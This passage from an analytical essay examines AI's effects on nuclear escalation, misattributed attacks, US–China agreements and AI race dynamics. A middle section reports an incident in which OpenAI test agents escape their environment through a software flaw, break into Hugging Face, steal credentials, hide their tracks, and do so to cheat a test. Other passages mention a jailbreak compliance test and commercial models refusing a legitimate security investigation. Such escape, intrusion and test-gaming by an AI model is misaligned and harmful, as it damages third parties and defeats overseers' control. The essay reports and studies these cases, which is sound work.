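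These experiments are weak evidence of how often a real government would escalate. Leaders have advisers, allies and secret intelligence, can ask for more time, and face the consequences of their decisions. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so it is unknown whether officials would have threatened nuclear force less often in the same scenarios. They cite an earlier US–China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *The Prompt War* (2025) adds that long games between AI players produce patterns too complex for researchers to isolate what drives escalation. The results are more useful as a warning about AI advice, because they show how much a model's recommendation can change with a deadline, a rewording or a second attempt.

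### How AI could help leaders hold back

Elbaum and Panter think calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They repeated the peaceful version of the Rivera game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, running it ten times for each change they tested. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the model's average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 percent.

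Escalation still rose over the 14 days, and the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. The same sensitivity can also increase escalation. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points. In a real crisis, officials will often give a model alarming information.

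A stronger argument for military AI is that people also misread crises, sometimes even when they have the correct information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The passengers would have survived if the crew had trusted the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues write that the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

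*A Stable Nuclear Future?* also allows that autonomous systems could give leaders more time and make nuclear escalation less likely. If AI analyses a warning in two minutes instead of ten, a leader gains eight minutes to check it or telephone the other side. The leader could also use those minutes to strike first. Faster analysis therefore helps most when neither side fears it will lose the war by waiting, but that fear is most common in a crisis.

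### The Lima and Shenzhen understandings

The United States and China have twice agreed to keep people involved. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, wrote that this agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy". According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have now made some form of this commitment.

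The second understanding followed a meeting between Xi and President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and at another he gave a much narrower version, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, VOA reported, so no text settles which version is right. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

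The table shows how the Lima understanding and Bessent's narrower version of the Shenzhen understanding would apply to five possible failures if both governments kept their word.

| Failure | Would Lima prevent it? | Would Shenzhen prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system launches a nuclear weapon on its own | Yes | Yes |
| A president orders a nuclear strike because an AI system wrongly reports an attack | No, a human decided | No, a human was involved |
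| An officer approves hundreds of AI-selected targets without checking them | No, unless the weapons are nuclear | No, a human was involved |
| Drones attack the wrong targets after a commander has launched the operation | No | Probably not, since a human launched it |
| An automated system retaliates against a small cyberattack | No | Only if retaliation counts as a major operation |

Both understandings rule out the most extreme case and leave most of the likelier ones open. The Lima promise is also easy to keep, because a state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike gains almost nothing by letting a machine launch them. In conventional war, speed can decide a battle, so governments have more reason to interpret the Shenzhen understanding narrowly. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a weapon's software waits for human approval, and the weapon's owner could change that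 setting during a crisis.

Liao argues that without clear limits on which decisions must remain in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also says there is a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. A more useful agreement would specify what the responsible person must know and how much time they must have, and would require automated systems to stop after a set number of exchanges. It would also need to cover automated retaliation in computer networks, which may hit a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

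## Attacks blamed on the wrong state

Even if a person approves every military decision, a state can strike a country that did nothing, because the evidence about who attacked it may be wrong. A third party may attack one power and leave traces that point to another. During a crisis, leaders who expect the worst of their rival may also mistake a terrorist attack, a criminal intrusion or a malfunction for the rival's first move.

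### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war because the third party would hope to come out unharmed, just as a catalyst drives a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged. No such war took place, and many specialists thought the idea unworkable.

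Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that the idea of catalytic nuclear war deserves another look. A terrorist group that cannot get a nuclear weapon may find it easier to provoke states that have them. A shorter version of his argument, Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, describes a "double-sided" attack, in which a third party strikes two rivals at once and convinces each that the other did it. In another scenario, false satellite images show one state moving its mobile nuclear missiles during a crisis, and its rival strikes first.

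These scenarios are invented, and the closest real case ended harmlessly. In 2016 a website falsely reported, without needing AI, that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too, and a public correction from the Israeli defence ministry was enough to settle the matter. But the two countries were not in a crisis with each other at the time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack, even though it had an extensive warning system.

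Few actors want a nuclear war, even between other countries, but more might want to wreck a negotiation or provoke sanctions. A forged attack could do either with much weaker evidence than it would take to start a nuclear war.

### How investigators identify an attacker

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, usually starts with technical traces. In a computer intrusion, investigators compare the malicious code with code from earlier attacks. They trace the servers the attacker used, look for clues to the programmers' native language in the code's comments and note the hours when the attacker was active. Governments can add intelligence, such as an intercepted conversation, a payment record or a spy's report. They also ask who had a reason to attack and who was capable of it.

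AI weakens technical traces more than other evidence of who carried out an attack. A model can write comments in any language and imitate a known group's style, and agents work around the clock, so investigators can't infer a time zone from their hours. Unrelated attackers who use the same model may also leave similar code. Judgements about capability also become less useful. Investigators could once assume that only a few states could carry out a complex intrusion, but the number of possible attackers grows as criminals gain similar tools.

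Intercepts and human sources remain more reliable, since people still have to give orders and pay for things, but forged audio and video could contaminate them. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that such forgeries can fabricate a provocation, hide its source and shorten the time leaders have to decide. New standards for recording an image's origin may partly reduce these risks.

AI also helps investigators. A model can read an intruder's activity log much faster than a person can. Some attackers leave a record with the company whose model they use, as GTG-1002 did with Anthropic, though those who run an open-weight model privately do not.

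### The 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software disrupted the Games' wireless network and website, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians restored the systems by the next morning. Security researchers, who named the software Olympic Destroyer, found code resembling the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Other researchers saw similarities with Chinese groups. North Korea had just sent athletes and senior officials to the Games, so a hasty accusation could have damaged a rare improvement in relations between the two Koreas.

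On 24 February, The Washington Post reported that US intelligence officials blamed Russia's GRU and believed it had tried to make the attack look North Korean. On 8 March, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, published technical proof of the forgery. The program's hidden record of the tools used to build it exactly matched the one in a known Lazarus file, but the rest of the program showed that its makers had used different tools. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over attacks including this one and NotPetya.

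Anonymous officials named a culprit after about two weeks, researchers published proof of the forgery after four weeks, and prosecutors brought charges after 32 months. The forgers had made a mistake that an AI system might have caught by checking the planted clues against the rest of the program.

A short calculation shows how better forgery changes what a trace is worth. Suppose code resembling State B's turns up in 80 percent of the attacks B carries out and in 20 percent of those by others. In calm times, officials think there is a 20 percent chance that B is behind an attack. When they find such code, the probability rises to

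(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 percent.

In a crisis, officials start from 60 percent, and the same code raises their estimate to 86 percent. Now suppose AI makes imitation so easy that the code turns up in 80 percent of attacks, whoever carries them out. The code then no longer helps identify the attacker, so the estimate should stay at 20 percent in calm times and 60 percent in a crisis. Officials who have not noticed the change will still raise their estimate to 86 percent in a crisis.

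### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, someone broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts open-weight models and data. The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents that belonged to OpenAI and were acting without its knowledge.

OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software store. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and went looking for them there. Identifying the source then took several days:

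- **11 to 13 July:** The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code collections.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without naming a culprit.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in a test, which nobody yet connected to Hugging Face.
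- **20 July:** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation.
- **21 July:** OpenAI made the link public.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. The leading commercial models had refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The analysis showed what the intruder had done, but not who the intruder was or which model it was running.

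The agents had covered their tracks but apparently had not tried to frame anyone. They stored files in the account of another company's customer and sent some of their traffic through a machine rented by a customer of a third company. There was no human order to intercept, and an outsider would have found it hard to guess the motive, which was to cheat in a test. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* describes "days of speculation" before OpenAI's announcement.

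Researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The public had previously assumed the operation was much smaller.

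In this case, the source of the automated attack was unclear for nine days after the break-in began, even though both companies were in the same country and willing to compare evidence. Nobody blamed the wrong party, and the answer came faster than it had after the Olympics attack. But the decisive clue was a match between files that each company held separately, and two hostile governments might never have compared them.

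### From a smaller conflict to a great-power war

A mistaken accusation becomes most dangerous when the two powers already back opposite sides in somebody else's war. Kempkey and colleagues model the path from such conflicts to a war between great powers as

risk = rate of smaller conflicts × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation).

Involvement is the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, escalation is the chance that this creates serious pressure for a wider war, and de-escalation is the chance that they defuse that pressure. In the formula's original notation, the result is a probability given that a smaller conflict has begun. But the first factor is a rate, so the result makes more sense as the expected number of great-power wars a year.

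In an invented example, five new conflicts start each year, with a 20 percent chance of involvement, a 10 percent chance of escalation and a 5 percent chance that de-escalation fails. Multiplying these figures gives 0.005 wars a year, or one every 200 years. Raising the three chances to 30, 15 and 10 percent gives 0.0225 wars a year, or about one every 44 years, which is 4.5 times the original risk.

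A false attribution can raise the last three factors by drawing in a power that had stayed out, making an accident look deliberate, and leading each side to dismiss the other's reassurances as lies. Kempkey and colleagues consider it likely that involvement and escalation will increase as AI advances, and somewhat likely that the ability to de-escalate will decline. Like their terrorism ratings, these ratings cover only the direction of change, and the changes may be small.

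The Cold War is the main evidence against them. The superpowers armed or supported opposing sides in dozens of proxy wars, none of which became a direct war between the two. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful crisis management rather than low pressure. Between 1977 and 1984, for instance, American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and officers had to assess each one. In 58 cases where a great power had committed to defending an ally, adversaries escalated anyway 41 percent of the time.

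The record fits either explanation. If each of 40 proxy wars had an independent 5 percent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be a 13 percent chance that none did. Future risk depends on whether the old restraints still work. Leaders had hours to decide, practised ways of communicating, and a shared understanding of which acts would risk nuclear war. Patrons also had some distance from the groups they supported, so neither superpower had to treat every attack by a proxy as an attack by its rival.

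Those brakes are most needed where a formal commitment or a nuclear rivalry already exists. A clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, could trigger the US defence treaty with the Philippines, so a forged order or a hijacked drone would be more dangerous there than between countries with no such commitment or rivalry.

### Proxies and denials

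Governments also exploit uncertainty about who attacked. On 8 April 2015, hackers took the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages in the name of a "CyberCaliphate" that claimed to support the Islamic State. Jihadists had killed 17 people in and around Paris three months earlier, so the claim was easy to believe. By June, French investigators suspected a Russian hacking group. The French government did not formally blame the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, until April 2025.

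A government can also hire criminals or tolerate them in return for favours. Guilty and innocent governments will both deny an attack, so a denial by itself is almost no evidence. Cooperation, such as arresting the suspects or handing over server records, is better evidence of innocence because it would harm a guilty government. Even then, officials may give up a few hackers to protect the people who hired them.

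A government's denial can also be sincere but wrong. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company, investigators might have found the name of an American server in the company's logs, while US officials truthfully said they knew of no operation. The Chinese government would have had good reason to suspect that those officials were lying.

A government that retaliates only when it is nearly certain who attacked it lets rivals attack through proxies at little risk. If it accepts weaker proof, a third party can more easily trick it into retaliating against the wrong state. AI makes this trade-off harder if it helps both proxies to hide and third parties to forge evidence.

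Deniability can also limit a conflict. Between 2014 and 2022, Russia used proxies in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine to pursue its aims without a direct confrontation with NATO. Kempkey and colleagues note that escalation came when Russia abandoned this approach and invaded openly. A state that publicly names its attacker may feel obliged to retaliate, whereas doubt about who was responsible gives its leaders an excuse to wait. This also benefits the attacker and may encourage more attacks.

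### What a hotline can settle

Chan proposes an emergency line on AI between Washington and Beijing, partly for the case in which a non-state actor disguises an attack as the work of one of them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the September 2026 summit. The model for such a line is the link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. In 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises".

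A call between governments can settle a question if the other side can check the answer. One government can warn that it has lost control of an automated system and identify the addresses the system is using, so the victim can block them. The two governments can compare stolen credentials and server names, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. A leader can also ask the other side to wait a few hours before responding, and offer to keep forces in place where satellites can see them.

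A call between the two governments cannot show that a denial is honest or identify a third party that neither knows about. The best evidence may come from a spy or a secret intercept that the accuser will not reveal, and sharing even ordinary technical data can show a rival what the victim can detect.

For a hotline to help, the other side also has to answer. Beijing did not answer American calls after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, and OpenAI's agents did most of their damage to Hugging Face in that length of time. The officials who staff the existing lines also lack the specialist knowledge to judge an AI incident, and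 the governments have no shared definition of one.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' talks about military encounters at sea. Specialists could use the meetings to agree in advance which records to exchange and whom to call. They would still need their governments' permission to share those records in a crisis.

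## Why the threat pushes states to race

Many American officials and AI companies would rather protect against attackers by having stronger AI, which means building it sooner, than rely on a hotline that helps governments after something has gone wrong.

### The case for staying ahead

The argument for racing starts from the claim that somebody will build dangerous AI whatever any one country decides. The country with the strongest model can search its own networks for weaknesses and fix them before any attacker has an equal model. Countries that depend on the leader's models will also tend to accept its safety rules. A state that holds back leaves these advantages to others, perhaps to a government that is careless with its models or uses them to attack. A responsible state should therefore stay ahead, even if it would prefer that nobody built such systems.

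Treasury Secretary Bessent made this case on CNBC on 20 November 2026. The Straits Times reported his view that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also claimed that every AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. That is wrong, because the GTG-1002 spies used Claude and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that Chinese models are one important source of danger.

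In September, Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument from a laboratory, and calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

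Anthropic also considers a close race dangerous in itself, because companies that fear being overtaken test less and governments hesitate to regulate them. It adds that Chinese developers, with whom it competes, take fewer precautions. In a US government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

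Critics question the assumption that the United States is the responsible party. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. That is true in principle, but GTG-1002 is evidence of a threat abroad. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so such evidence gives each government a reason to fear the other.

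### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has tried to combine staying ahead in AI with caution. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI models to be improved more slowly, for two reasons. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

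He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, to check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

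The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposed slowing down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". But Trump and Amodei agree on keeping China behind, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. 80,000 Hours puts that lead at about six and a half months. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the lead would last 13 months. In that time the American companies would make six and a half months of progress, which would give them an extra six and a half months for safety work. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which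 is more than the present lead allows. This helps explain why he also wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

But Chinese progress would probably slow too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models' answers, published research and proven methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in November 2025, reached a similar figure from computing power alone. It estimated that the United States had ten times as much as China, which was worth a lead of one to two years. If these estimates are right, limits on American development would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

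Another difficulty is that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how much further ahead they wanted to get before slowing down. None had a clear answer. If a larger lead is always better, there is never a time to slow down, so a government that meant to slow down eventually would have to name the required lead in advance.

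### The same argument in Beijing

Chinese officials can make the same argument in reverse, that American companies will build dangerous AI whatever China does. Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos to repair their systems, but it does not sell its models in China. A Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. By Bessent's reasoning, China's best defence is to have its own frontier AI laboratory.

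Some American statements would worry Beijing even if it had no wish to lead in AI. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

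This is a security dilemma, in which both governments could be acting purely out of fear. Washington restricts chips to keep dangerous models out of hostile hands. Beijing treats the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back and invests in its own chip industry. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese laboratories learn to get more out of the chips they have. Beijing can also restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for guided missiles and drones. Washington then has new evidence of a determined rival and another reason to hurry.

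War games suggest how such a race might end. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which players led governments and AI companies. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves. The evidence consists of three organisers' recollections of games with no real stakes, so it shows what players find tempting rather than what governments would do.

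### How much safety would competitors give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the pressure to cut corners on safety, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

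| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI works | 1 |
| A rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| Any team's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, written e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The upper end is close to Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium level of safety. Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, which matters only if the team wins, and each team wins with probability 1/n. The gain equals the cost when

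s × e ÷ μ = 1/n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own recklessness. It also falls as enmity between teams grows. It rises when capability varies more widely among teams, because skill, rather than cutting corners, then decides more races.

The model gives these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as dropping all precautions:

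| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and when all capabilities are public, the strongest team has to worry about a close second. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

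There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

In the formula s = Δ/e, the leader's safety level (s) rises with its lead (Δ) and falls with enmity (e). This supports Anthropic's claim that a close race is dangerous, but it also means that efforts to widen a lead can backfire if they increase enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.6. If chip controls widen the lead to 0.4 but also raise enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.5.

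These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race has a single finish line, only the winner's AI matters, and more safety always means less speed. They also assume that each team's capability is independent of the others', so no team copies or steals from another, and that no terrorist might get hold of the winner's AI. The direction of each effect is therefore more informative than the percentages.

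In a newer model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the value of winning. The New Indian Express describes one outcome in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. This situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when the supply of chips shrinks. The newspaper's columnist complains that Amodei discusses chip controls at length but barely mentions sharing information about AI incidents with China.

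### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts two assumptions behind the call for a race to superintelligence and argues that they make the race self-defeating. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. A state that wanted to win would then face three dangers:

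- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished.
- **Loss of control.** The advantage is decisive only if the AI improves too quickly for others to catch up. Such rapid improvement leaves little time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of a system that can defeat foreign armies could also use it to seize power at home.

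Better security does not remove the danger of war, because a rival that cannot steal the project's results has more reason to attack. If the rival's spies can steal them, it keeps pace and racing gains the state little.

In the paper's example of the resulting game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so even weak verification could be enough to justify it.

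That low threshold depends on setting the value of being left behind at 0. If falling under a rival's complete control were worth −50, a state would need to be about 86 percent sure that its rival would hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* itself gives a case in which racing is rational. In that case, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether racing is more dangerous than being beaten and how far verification could reduce the 20 percent chance that China builds it.

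Supporters of a lead can also reply that they want less than military dominance. A lead of a few months may be enough to find and repair software flaws, and it would leave China's nuclear deterrent intact. *The Manhattan Trap* allows for this reply, since it treats a general technological lead as a separate policy that need not include a race to superintelligence. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line.

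The claim that a lead is only for defence is weaker when the people making it also want the lead to keep growing. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and increasing, and an "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. Chinese officials would find it hard to tell from outside whether such a project was meant only for defence.

Beijing also may not take superintelligence seriously enough to go to war over it. Astral Codex Ten took this view in late 2025. But *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if China is not trying to build superintelligence, the United States does not need to build it first.

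### When building faster helps defenders

Whether the threat of hostile access is a reason to build advanced AI faster depends on how the hostile actor would get it. Suppose a terrorist group will be able to download a dangerous model on a fixed date, whatever American companies do. If those companies build an equivalent model six months sooner, defenders gain six months to prepare. But suppose open-weight developers reproduce each frontier model after four months. Building the model six months sooner then gives it to the terrorists six months sooner too, and defenders still have only four months to prepare.

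ChinaTalk's estimates imply that following American companies roughly halves the Chinese delay. American security agencies have accused six Chinese companies of building their models on answers from American ones. If the agencies are right, the Chinese models that Bessent calls dangerous get part of their ability from the American lead he wants to preserve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

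Supporters of seeking a lead can answer that the remedy is to stop the copying and theft. Better security would strengthen their argument, but only if it came before development sped up, because faster development under today's protections would give hostile actors more to copy.

The leader also has to use its time for defence. Firefox's patches show that this can work, but a patch protects only those who install it. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. Six months may be too short to protect a hospital with old computers, though it is plenty for a browser that updates itself.

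Amodei's plan also relies on the same lead both to develop models more carefully and to give defenders a head start. If American companies spend all six and a half months finishing a model more carefully, a Chinese equivalent may arrive at the same time, leaving defenders no head start. Companies could ease this conflict by giving the finished model to defenders and delaying its public release. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the real gap, because Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from. This approach depends on keeping everyone else from accessing the model in the meantime, and outsiders got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

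## Why the threat gives rivals a reason for restraint

American and Chinese companies can each tighten security in their own laboratories, but not in the other country's. A terrorist who gets nothing from one country's models can try the other's. Each country's safety therefore depends partly on how careful its rival is, which gives both governments a reason for restraint.

### The shared-interest argument

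The Brookings collection grew out of a dialogue between American and Chinese specialists that Brookings has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. In it, Chan argues that the United States and China are both potential targets of AI-enabled attacks and are in the best position to prevent them, because they have most of the top models and the most powerful computing clusters. But if only one of them tightens its safeguards, attackers can move to the least restrictive model in the other, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

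Users already switch models in this way, as Hugging Face did when American models refused to help investigate its break-in. In the US government test that Anthropic cited, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests and American models with 8 percent. Someone who could try both would still get help with 94 percent of the requests even if the American models refused everything. If DeepSeek's model were as strict as the American ones, the figure would fall to between 8 and 16 percent, depending on how many of the same requests both complied with. On these numbers, the United States would gain far more from better Chinese safeguards than from perfecting its own.

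The calculation does not hold for open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals. For these models, the two governments would have to agree on what developers may publish. Werbach (2025) points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that both governments now favour open-weight development.

Zheng Lefeng thinks cooperation against non-state actors is easier than cooperation on military or economic matters because neither side has to limit the other's AI. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from before the May 2026 summit, Chan says practical steps do not require broad trust or a compromise on national interests. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, is less hopeful, and expects such measures to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using the technology against each other.

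Brundage and Werner (2025) observe in *America First Meets Safety First* that as the two powers race to advance the frontier, third parties can replicate their systems more easily.

### A model of racing with leaks

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, as described earlier, leave out third parties, so this invented example adds them. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Each state that races also causes expected harm h to both countries, because hostile actors obtain some of what it builds and may attack either. It also gains protection d for itself, because newer models help it find and repair its own weaknesses.

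| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −h, 4 − h + d |
| **A races** | 4 − h + d, −h | 2 − 2h + d, 2 − 2h + d |

When both race, each suffers from two sets of leaks but gains only its own protection. Let n = h − d, the net cost that a state's own racing adds for that state. A then compares its options:

- If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 − n from racing. Restraint is better when n is above 1.
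- If B races, A gets −h from restraint and 2 − h − n from racing. Restraint is better when n is above 2.

Below 1, racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. Between 1 and 2, the game is a stag hunt. Above 2, restraint is better for A whatever B does. The table below shows A's payoffs in one example of each case.

| h | d | n | Both restrain | A races alone | A restrains alone | Both race | Result |
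|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Racing dominates |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | Stag hunt |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −3 | −3.5 | Restraint dominates |

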